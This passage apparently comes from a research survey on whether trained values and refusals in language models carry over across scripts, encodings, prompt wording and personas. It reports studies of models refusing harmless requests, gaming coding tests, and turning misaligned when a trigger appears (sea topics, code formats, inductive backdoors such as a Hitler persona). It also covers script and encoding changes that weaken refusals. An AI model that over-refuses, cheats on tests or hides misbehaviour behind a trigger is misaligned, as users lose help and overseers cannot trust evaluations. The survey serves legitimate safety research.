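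*The Latin Substrate* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that the same sentence in different scripts activates substantially overlapping features. Both findings could be right, because Verma and colleagues selected units for their association with particular languages, and such units may be the most sensitive to script. Neither finding shows whether a value would transfer.

The effect of script on comprehension also varies. *VakyArth* (2026) tested how well models understand implied meaning in four Indian languages. Average accuracy was 76.5% in the native scripts and 70.6% in Latin letters, but the difference was 23 points for one model in Malayalam and zero for another in Hindi. A researcher therefore can't estimate the effect of a script change once and apply that estimate to every model.

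*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows that a refusal rate alone can be very misleading. When Arabic requests were written in Latin letters instead of Arabic script, the average refusal rate of ten open models fell from 93.2% to 25.4%, but the share of replies that addressed the harmful request only went from 5.6% to 5.0%. Text on an unrelated subject replaced most of the lost refusals. Across all the scripts and models, only 1% of 12,000 replies contained specific harmful content.

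The models could often work out what the converted requests meant. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning from four similar options 78.5% of the time, but its answers rarely addressed the same requests. When Bin Safi had five models restore the usual spelling before answering, refusals increased in 11 of 15 comparisons. The proxy goal "refuse harmful requests only in the native script" explains these results poorly, because it would lead to harmful answers rather than irrelevant ones. However, the largest model (27 billion parameters) addressed 14% of the Arabic requests written in Latin letters, so models that read an unfamiliar script more fluently may behave differently.

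Behaviour might transfer between two languages because they are related or because they look alike in writing. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. They tested the models on Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese, which are all related to Arabic but use three different scripts, and on Japanese, Korean and French as unrelated controls.

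OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B improved from 45.3% to 78.8% on average. It gained 44 points in Hebrew, but also 33 in French and 29 in Japanese. Models that started with high scores barely improved. After adjustment for starting accuracy, the related languages gained 8.2 points less than the controls. Hebrew showed no clear advantage, although its script is of the same type as Arabic's. This is a weak test of script because the two alphabets share no letters.

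GPT-OSS-120B gained even more, 41 points, without any fine-tuning when it could reason before answering. The Arabic training had probably taught the fine-tuned model how to answer this kind of question, not anything specific to Arabic's relatives. The experiment measures reading comprehension and doesn't directly measure values, but the same mistake is possible in studies of values. If refusal training in Arabic improved refusal in Hebrew, a researcher would need to check whether it also improved refusal in an unrelated language, such as Japanese, before crediting the relationship between Arabic and Hebrew.

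### What makes two languages share representations?

Real languages mix too many influences to show why a model treats some of them alike. In two studies from October 2026, researchers therefore invented pairs of languages and trained small models on them from scratch.

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated sentences in two languages from layers of rules. The languages shared the upper layers, which represented meaning, but had separate lower layers, which represented vocabulary and local grammar. The number of separate layers set the distance between the languages.

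The researchers distinguished two ways a model can represent languages similarly. In *geometric similarity*, sentences close together in one language have translations that are close together in the other. In *alignment*, the model also stores the same information along the same internal directions, so a simple classifier that detects this information in one language works in the other without adjustment. Doshi and colleagues argue that transfer between languages depends on alignment.

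Similarity appeared even when the researchers trained a separate model on each language, and it weakened as the distance grew. Alignment required code-switching, the mixing of two languages within a sentence. Let ε be the probability of replacing a phrase with its equivalent in the other language, and *P* the number of training sentences. The amount of data needed for alignment followed

*P* ∝ 1/ε.

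If one million sentences were enough when the model saw 10% of phrases in the other language, it would need about ten million at 1%. Without code-switching, adding data did not produce substantial alignment.

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) found another way to align two languages. The languages had no words in common, never appeared together, and described the same arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 112, which wrapped around like the hours on a clock. Addition alone does not determine which number in one language matches which number in the other. If *a* + *b* = *c*, then 2*a* + 2*b* = 2*c*, so a model could match every number with its double and still get every sum right.

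Other operations remove this ambiguity. Subtraction identifies zero, because *a* − *a* = 0 for every number. Comparing two numbers to find the larger identifies all of them, because only the correct matching preserves their order. The researchers trained models on different operations and measured the cosine similarity between the directions for matching numbers. They then trained each model in one language to recognize answers equal to 0, or equal to 1, and tested it in the other language, where guessing would score 50%.

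| Operations in training | Similarity for 0 | Similarity for other numbers | Transfer of "equals 0" | Transfer of "equals 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49% | 49% |
| Addition, taught as two separate tasks | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49% | 55% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.79 | 0.03 | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and finding the larger number | 0.88 | 0.84 | 78% | 77% |

Models transferred what they learned in one language to the other only when it depended on a number represented the same way in both. Yet even the models trained only on addition used nearly the same set of internal directions for both languages, so finding a shared set inside a model is not enough to predict transfer.

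The two studies reach different conclusions about whether alignment needs mixed text, but their languages and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Together they suggest the hypothesis that a trained value transfers to another language to the extent that the model aligns, across the two languages, the concepts the value depends on. If so, among languages the model understands equally well, refusal should transfer better to those that often appear mixed with English in pretraining. Transfer should also vary by subject. A model might refuse to help with poisoning in a second language but fail to refuse a request that depends on a less common concept, such as coercive control.

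Nobody has tested these predictions, and recognizing that an answer equals zero is much simpler than applying a value. Alignment may also not be enough, because the models that Aziz and colleagues tested often failed to refuse in low-resource languages even though the same direction marked harm in those languages.

### Encodings and mismatched generalization

According to Bin Safi, most research on encodings and similar changes of form relies on an explanation that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in 2023, now known as mismatched generalization. On this explanation, safety training generalizes less widely than the capabilities it is meant to restrain, so a model may be able to read and answer a request in a form that its safety training never covered. This leaves open whether the model has learned a proxy goal or has a habit of refusal that does not extend to the new form.

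Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, used reversible rewritings to compare the two kinds of generalization directly. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini solved no rewritten mathematics problems and gave no harmful answers to rewritten requests. After fine-tuning on rewritten text, it solved 88% of the rewritten problems, compared with 83% of the ordinary ones, but it gave harmful answers to 74.3% of the rewritten requests, compared with 13.3% of the ordinary ones.

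Those figures overstate how badly safety training fails to generalize, because a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful examples in the new form. A version of Llama-3-8B that learned the new form from harmless examples alone gives a cleaner comparison. It solved about as many mathematics problems in rewritten text as in ordinary text (64.3% and 67%), but its rate of harmful answers was 40.3% in rewritten text and 1.7% in ordinary text.

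When the researchers made harmful examples a fifth of the training data, the rate rose to 79.7% in rewritten text but only 5.3% in ordinary text. The bad behaviour barely spread from rewritten to ordinary text, whereas the effects of harmful English training spread to all eight languages in the Tiny Aya experiment. Llama's existing safety training in ordinary text may have suppressed the behaviour there.

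Other values weakened too. In rewritten text, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a user's mistaken opinion 68.7% of the time, up from 52%, and gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions 15.7% of the time, up from 2%.

Li and colleagues also corrupted the rewritten text by increasing amounts, which produced something close to a dose-response curve. The table shows results for two types of corruption on Llama-3-8B, after the model was fine-tuned on data that included the harmful examples.

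| Strength of corruption | Type A: mathematics solved | Type A: harmful answers | Type B: mathematics solved | Type B: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.0% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 52.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 18.0% | 10.0% | 60.7% |
| 40% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 36.0% |

With type A, harmful answers disappeared as the model lost the ability to read the text, but with type B they continued long after the model had stopped solving mathematics problems. This is possibly because a mathematics problem can depend on every number, whereas a few recognizable words may reveal the subject of a harmful request. If so, mathematics scores are a poor measure of whether the model understood the request.

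### The missing experiment

Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* that safety tuning worked only on the linguistic form used in training and failed on even minimal variations of it.

No published study appears to have trained a value into a model in one script or artificial dialect and then measured both the value and comprehension at increasing distances from it. Studies of artificial dialects can adjust the distance, but they measure only performance on ordinary language tasks. Li and colleagues measured values and ability together, but most of the values came from earlier commercial training whose data they did not control. Their results therefore show that aligned behaviour can weaken while ability survives, but not what rule the original training taught.

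## Do models tie their behaviour to the format and wording of a prompt?

Released models change their behaviour in response to incidental features of a prompt. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. When a user asked "Is 5+8=13?", the model replied that this was wrong, then gave 5+8=13 as the right answer. Something about the question had triggered a habit of correcting the user. This was not a capability failure, since the model could do the sum.

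Murray and colleagues attribute such errors to the way developers assemble data for post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting false claims. Each dataset also has its own style. If the coding examples happen to use unusually formal language, a model can learn to respond to formal language with code. The datasets rarely include examples that show when a behaviour should not occur.

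### Searching for misplaced behaviour

To find these errors, Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF, which needs only a model's replies and a written description of the unwanted behaviour. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks up to five features of a prompt, such as "The query is in Russian", from a list drawn from real training prompts.
2. A language model writes a prompt with those features, and the model under test answers it.
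3. Another model scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour.
4. Features of the highest-scoring prompts become more likely choices in the next round.

Each round typically produces 360 prompts. The program runs for up to 20 rounds, usually in 15 parallel searches, and then returns its best finds. The table gives the percentage of 75 finds that actually showed the unwanted behaviour.

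| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Fixing on the task and ignoring other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
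| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures measure how well a deliberate search for failures succeeded, not how often the failures occur in ordinary use. A score of 100 for refusals means the model wrongly refused all 75 prompts the search returned, but it may still refuse very few harmless requests from real users. A low score could also mean the search worked badly for that behaviour, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge for mathematics.

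The failures generally persisted across repeated sampling and rewording. The researchers reworded 45 of the top prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The failures generally appeared in tens of percent of answers, only slightly less often than with the original wording. Some, however, depended on very small differences in wording. Haiku answered "No" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials, but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers tried dozens of versions and found no clear rule for which wordings caused the error.

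### Tracing the behaviour to training data

The companies behind most of these models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check what caused the failures. Tülu 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, is an exception. Murray and colleagues wrote a second program, TURF, that starts from a bad answer, finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data, and counts the features that the matching prompts share.

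Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF attributed 831 of the 1,000 matches to such vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Mathematical notation had a similar effect. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts used LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. In the same dataset, 65% of the answers called a Python library that Tülu 3 cannot run. When the researchers added LaTeX to other problems without changing their content, the model called the library 50% more often, made up the library's output, and got more answers wrong.

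The language of a prompt can act as a cue in the same way. Tülu 3 learned to give short answers in Malay by copying the style of its Malay training examples. When someone asked in English how many planets there are, it listed them, but in Malay it gave only the number. A researcher who compared the helpfulness of the two answers might wrongly attribute the difference to poor comprehension or different values.

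One case involves something closer to a value. Tülu 3's training data included several refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, apparently to teach the model to protect confidential information. The model instead refused a wide range of harmless questions about that phone.

### Changing the data changes the behaviour

A match between training data and behaviour could be a coincidence, so Murray and colleagues also changed the data and retrained the model. About 11,000 of Tülu 3's training examples teach it to push back against users. In about 250 of these, the response rejects a false claim about an invention in the user's question, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The finished model also rejected true claims in questions of that format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

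All 250 of those examples asked the same form of question and contained a false claim. Testing models on true claims in the same form shows whether they respond to the form or to the falsity, which makes this a cue-conflict test on data that developers actually used. When the researchers removed false-claim examples from the training data or added true-claim examples, the models rejected fewer true claims and still rejected more than 90% of false ones. Removing the rest of the push-back dataset also reduced the error, so examples unrelated to inventions had contributed to it.

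Tülu 3 often ended solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in over 100,000 training examples. Models trained on the same problems without the phrase never used it.

Later preference training and reinforcement learning did not reliably remove these habits, strengthening some and weakening others. The habits the researchers checked were present in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3. The Claude models failed much less often, though still sometimes, when given Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Tests that use a bare question may therefore overstate how often a model fails in a real product.

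### Sentence structure as a cue

A model can respond to a cue as abstract as the order of parts of speech. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same grammatical pattern.

To study this in a controlled setting, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on about 21,600 statements linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of statements correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in a pattern from another kind of fact. When they kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was still 93%. When they put random words in the pattern, accuracy fell to 13%,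 so structure alone was not enough.

This design can separate three explanations. A model that had memorized the link between Paris and France would do well in any pattern. A model that relied on particular words would do well with synonyms and badly with opposites. Only a model that relied on sentence structure should do well with opposites but fail when the pattern changes.

Shaib and colleagues found similar drops in released models. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 69% to 36% when the pattern was unfamiliar. This evidence is weaker because they do not know whether GPT-4o trained on those patterns. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, so a model that found some wordings harder than others would also show a drop.

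Refusal also depended partly on sentence structure, not just on the content of the request. When the researchers attached to harmful requests sentence patterns from a reasoning dataset that contained no refusals, OLMo-2-7B usually refused fewer of them. Patterns from another kind of task more often increased refusals. The researchers checked only a few of the resulting answers for real harm, so it is unclear how much dangerous help the model would give.

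### Misbehaviour that waits for a cue

Harmful behaviour can also become tied to a cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples with the bad training examples, training on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. After each remedy, models looked much better on standard questions but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the bad examples.

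The first experiment used recipes as training data. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, and every other recipe was safe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned. They asked the models the eight standard questions about topics such as boredom and making money, each in an ordinary version and a sea-related one, and sampled 100 answers to each.

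When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. When a user wanted to make "a quick buck", the rate was 4.3% if the question mentioned the maritime industry and zero if it didn't. The model's score on a test of common misconceptions stayed the same. GPT-4.1 kept the two kinds of question apart less consistently and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions too.

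The data contained no safe fish recipes, so a model had to tie poisoning to fish to fit the data. In this respect the experiment resembles the one that made African American English a signal for bad medical advice. Unexpectedly, the behaviour spread from poisonous ingredients to bad advice on any subject connected to the sea.

In the second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the standard questions with no special instructions, and again with an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

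| Model | Share of insecure code in training | No special instructions | Code-format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when only a tenth of the data was good, the models looked almost harmless on the standard test. Other reminders of programming, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, brought the misbehaviour back. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When its bad examples were security advice instead of code, a request to explain things to a complete beginner triggered the misbehaviour.

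GPT-4o's misaligned answers to a question about having one wish peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined, a pattern not visible in the averages. The researchers trained six models at several of these shares and still found the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Training on good data afterwards worked better. The researchers trained models that had been fine-tuned entirely on insecure code on a further 10,000 helpful and harmless replies. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code-format instruction, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave none. So some of the misaligned behaviour survived, but 0.41% is only about ten answers in 2,400, and most of those were to two of the eight questions.

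Dubiński and colleagues also revisited a control from the original insecure-code study, in which users asked for insecure code to use in teaching. When the researchers framed the test questions as teaching materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while GPT-4o hardly changed. The earlier finding that a legitimate request prevents emergent misalignment therefore holds for GPT-4.1 only when the test does not resemble the training.

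### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, deliberately ties unwanted behaviour to a cue in the prompt. When useful training data also demonstrates something unwanted, such as cheating on a coding test, developers can add an instruction that asks for that behaviour during training, then leave it out when people use the model. The idea is that training a model to cheat when the prompt tells it to is less likely to make the model dishonest in general. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

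A prompt can often still bring out the unwanted behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of bad advice with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no instruction and 48.1% of the time with the same instruction used in training.

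That instruction openly asks for malice, so the return of bad behaviour is not very surprising. Dubiński and colleagues found a more troubling case in GPT-4.1. After they trained it on insecure code with the same instruction, harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" also produced misaligned answers. The harmless instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

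The instructions that bring a behaviour back can be hard to guess. In another experiment, the training data led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used a certain format. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most training runs when the test did not include the instruction. When the test did include it, the model identified as Hitler almost every time, and it still did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. After training with a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt brought the behaviour back.

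### Why the learned dependence confounds the results

These findings make it hard to tell how well inoculation works. Let *M*(*A*, *B*) be the rate of misbehaviour after training with instruction *A* and testing with instruction *B*, and let 0 stand for no instruction. The usual measure of success for an inoculation prompt *P* is

*M*(0, 0) − *M*(*P*, 0).

Training and testing conditions match in the first term but differ in the second. A model may tie everything it learns to any instruction that was always present in training, regardless of the instruction's content. Its misbehaviour will then fall at test time even if *P* explained nothing, and useful behaviour learned from the same data may also fall.

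A better comparison includes an irrelevant instruction *N*, such as a sentence about the weather. The difference *M*(*N*, 0) − *M*(*P*, 0) gives the part of the effect that depends on the content of *P*. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes earlier work that attributes some of the benefit of inoculation to conditioning on any fixed prompt. Researchers can also paraphrase *P* throughout training, so that no single wording is always present.

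The confound probably does not explain everything. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used 64 paraphrases of an inoculation prompt and found that inoculation still reduced misalignment. They also tested their own method on a 120-billion-parameter model, first training it on documents about a special mode, named by an invented word, in which AI systems may misbehave. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with instructions that placed it in this mode.

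When tested without the invented word on topics outside its fine-tuning data, the model misbehaved 17% of the time. A model that had received the same instructions but had never read the documents misbehaved 41% of the time, so the meaning of the instructions mattered, not just their presence. However, similar instructions without the invented word also increased misbehaviour, and the method did not work reliably in models of other sizes.

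### When clean data strengthens a cue

Adding examples of good behaviour to a model's training data can teach it to link a bad habit to a particular cue, rather than weaken the habit. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed one copy of a small Qwen model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned a second copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the second copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the ordinary model for other users, the second copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

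Their explanation is a simple regression model. In the first 5,000 examples, the number task and the name always occur together, so either could account for the trait. Training favours the task, because it is the more prominent feature. The extra lists show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The expected strength of the trait when the name appears is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀)).

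*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of trait-carrying and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is about 0.03 for the 5,000 lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean ones are added. Clarke and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and it cannot explain why very large amounts of trait-carrying data sometimes work without clean examples.

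The same thing happened with inoculation. When the Qwen model was trained only on examples of gaming a test, all with an inoculation prompt, it gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. When four-fifths of the examples were clean and had an ordinary prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt stayed at about 4.5%. These are the highest rates each model reached during training.

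*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that giving the inoculation prompt to only some examples, and varied neutral prompts to the rest, reduced the average amount of unwanted behaviour across six experiments and preserved more of the wanted behaviour. This appears to conflict with the increase in unwanted behaviour that Clarke and colleagues saw, but they saw it under the inoculation prompt itself, while the 2026 paper tested prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait. Clean examples could cause both results by making the model more sensitive to the exact cue. A developer would then see better results on ordinary tests while the unwanted behaviour grew stronger when the cue was present.

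### Evidence that realistic training reduces the problem

Most of these experiments trained a model on text it would not have written itself. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this with supervised fine-tuning. They instructed models to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained each model on either its own wrong answers or another model's. They then tested each model with the training instruction.

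| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% misaligned | 11.6% misaligned |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% misaligned | 2.1% misaligned |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% misaligned | 15.1% misaligned |

The DeepSeek and Qwen figures come from a separate run with a longer instruction. Training each model on its own answers clearly helped DeepSeek, partly helped GPT-4.1 and did almost nothing for Qwen. In the experiment with insecure code for teaching, it reduced GPT-4.1's conditional misalignment from 8.0% to zero. The researchers also ranked wrong answers from five models by how unlikely the model being trained was to write them. Less likely answers generally produced more misalignment under the instruction, in both DeepSeek and Qwen.

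Reasoning also helped. DeepSeek's rate was 6.3% after training on only the final answers from a Qwen model that had reasoned first, and 3.1% when the training data also included the reasoning. Reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" may work like a longer inoculation prompt, because it gives an innocent reason for each lie.

Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, possibly because its reinforcement learning uses both on-policy data and reasoning. The tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they do not show how the models behave with it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites evidence that inoculation gives only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning.

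### Proxy goals or switches?

A model with a proxy goal has one aim, whereas a model with a switch has learned several behaviours, and a cue determines which one appears. Most of the evidence here looks more like switches than proxy goals. Haiku's denial that 5+8=13 serves no obvious aim, since the rest of the reply contradicts it. The models with conditional misalignment misbehaved in many unrelated ways when the cue was present. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies both in general and in particular contexts, and that the usual remedies mainly affect the general ones.

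A switch can still meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, and Tülu 3's rejection of true claims about inventions is the best candidate. A little balancing data was enough for models to accept true claims and still reject false ones, so the ability was easy to acquire. The behaviour departed from the intended goal of correcting falsehoods but fitted another goal, "reject claims that come in this form", which had worked equally well on the 250 examples.

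The poisoned recipes do not count as goal misgeneralization, because the data required the model to treat fish differently. Inoculation is a more unusual case, because developers want the bad behaviour to depend on the prompt. They intend the model to learn "do this only when told to", but it learns a looser condition, so a request for honesty can also trigger the behaviour.

Researchers could put an obstacle in a model's way to test whether it is pursuing a goal or the prompt is only triggering a familiar pattern. The CoinRun agent, for example, got past enemies to reach the end of the level. Suppose a model that writes insecure code under a certain prompt learns that a reviewer will catch its usual mistake. If it aims to leave the program vulnerable, it should look for another way to do so, but if the prompt is only triggering a pattern, it is more likely to repeat the mistake or write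 secure code.

It would also help to correct the model's response to one cue and then test its responses to others. If examples of true claims about inventions stopped Tülu 3 from rejecting such claims, but it still wrongly contradicted users elsewhere, it would have several separate habits. If both errors disappeared, a general disposition to contradict people would be more likely.

Measuring a model's activations can help identify what triggers a switch in its behaviour. Kwon and colleagues compared a model's activations under various instructions with its activations on the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity of these activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the instructions' wording. For a habit of writing in capital letters, the figures were 0.90 and −0.24.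 A test that varies only the wording could therefore miss prompts that look different to a person but produce similar activations in the model.

These correlations do not establish that the internal state causes the behaviour. To establish that, researchers would have to change the state directly, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the behaviour returned. Even then, they would know only what triggers the behaviour, and it could still be either a fixed habit or the pursuit of a goal. Most of these studies scored single replies to standard questions, which cannot distinguish between the two.

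## Does a change of persona test the same thing?

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which brought back misbehaviour in inoculated models, works by giving the model a character to play. Developers want some values to hold whatever role a model takes on, so varying the persona seems a natural way to test them. But unlike a good translation, a change of persona often changes what the model ought to do. The intended behaviour also depends on how the experimenter introduces the persona.

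| Framing | Example | What should change | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt assigns the model a character | "You are a pirate captain" | Tone, opinions and what the character claims to know | Honesty towards the real user and refusal of dangerous requests |
| The model infers its character from training data | Fine-tuning on answers typical of a Victorian | Only what the training was meant to change | Everything else |
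| The prompt describes the user | "I'm a nurse" or "I'm 13" | Anything the description properly affects | Everything else |

A prompt that assigns a character is meant to change some of the model's behavior. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) separates qualities that may vary with a role, such as expert reasoning, from requirements that should not, such as following explicit instructions and not inventing details about the real world.

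A description of the user is part of the user's situation, not the surface form of the request. A nurse and a 13-year-old who ask about the same drug may need different answers, but if they both ask for a soup recipe, they should get the same one. Users can also lie about who they are, so the intended answer depends on how far developers want a model to trust them. A dialect can suggest similar facts about the user without stating them. Descriptions of the user have been studied less than characters assigned to the model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, set personas with fixed instructions and left open whether their results extend to contexts implied by a user's framing.

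### Why role-play is not a translation

Suppose a user asks a model to play a con artist who talks a fictional widow out of her savings. When the model lies to the widow, it is doing what the user asked, so those lies are not evidence that its honesty has failed to generalize. If the user then pauses the story to ask whether a real investment is safe, the model should answer honestly, and a lie at that point would be a failure.

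A fair test therefore needs behaviours that should hold in every role. Let *b*ₖ(*c*, *s*, *p*) be the probability of behaviour *k* when the model plays character *p*, with *c* and *s* standing for the content and the user's situation as before. The condition

*b*ₖ(*c*, *s*, *p*) = *b*ₖ(*c*, *s*, *p*′)

is reasonable if *k* is deceiving the real user, or giving usable instructions for a weapon under cover of a story. It is unreasonable if *k* is being rude.

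Behaviour that stays the same across roles can be a fault. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play characters ranging from moral paragons to pure villains, and they played them less faithfully as the characters became less moral. Models with strong safety training did particularly badly, apparently because that training carried over to fiction, where it doesn't help a user who wants a convincing villain. A researcher who counted every cruel line as a failure would have mistaken this for good generalization.

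Many choices in a story also reveal little about what the persona contributes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, compared the choices six models made with and without a persona at 3,846 decision points in 40 stories. In about three-quarters of cases, the character could also have made the choice the model made without the persona. Such choices resemble non-distinguishing levels, where a proxy and the intended goal lead to the same action. Where the model's default choice differed from the character's, the default was more cautious.

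### Characters inferred from training data

A model can also take on a character that nobody assigned. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asked for a bird species and the reply gave a name used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century. It gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

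Another dataset contained 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and true of many other people. After training on them, the model took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned. When the researchers gave these examples distinctive formatting and mixed them into a dataset that was 97% ordinary, well-behaved answers, the model took on the identity only with that formatting.

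Betley and colleagues explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. For a possible persona *H* and training data *D*,

P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *H*) × P(*H*).

A helpful modern assistant would almost never give only outdated bird names, so the data are strong evidence against that persona. They fit equally well with a speaker who is Victorian about everything and one who is Victorian only about birds, so the choice between these two depends on the prior probability P(*H*). Pretraining text includes many nineteenth-century speakers and presumably none who are Victorian only about birds, which favors the first. This explanation was made after the fact, and Betley and colleagues offer no general method for predicting the effect of a new dataset.

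If the intended goal was to use old bird names and otherwise answer normally, the result fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. GPT-4.1 presumably knows how many states there are, so this is not a capability failure. Its answers are consistent with another goal, "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would", which fits all 208 examples equally well.

### Do habits stay with the persona that learned them?

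Behaviour that developers intend for one persona can spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company rewarded playful language in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, and that the reward happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction as with it. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used such words more than its predecessor did. Reusing model-written answers as training data may have contributed, so generalization is not the only possible cause.

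Zhao and colleagues investigated what determines this spread. They trained 120 versions of two small models, each under one of 15 instructions and with one of four habits: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user or cheating on coding tests. If *B*(*p*) is how strongly a model shows the habit under persona *p*, the narrowness of what it learned is

Δ = *B*(training persona) − average *B*(other personas).

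With no instruction, a model takes on its default persona, the helpful assistant. Before training, one study measured how far each instruction moved the model's activations from this default. Habits learned under instructions further from the default tended to spread less. The average correlation between distance and narrowness (how little a habit spread) was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

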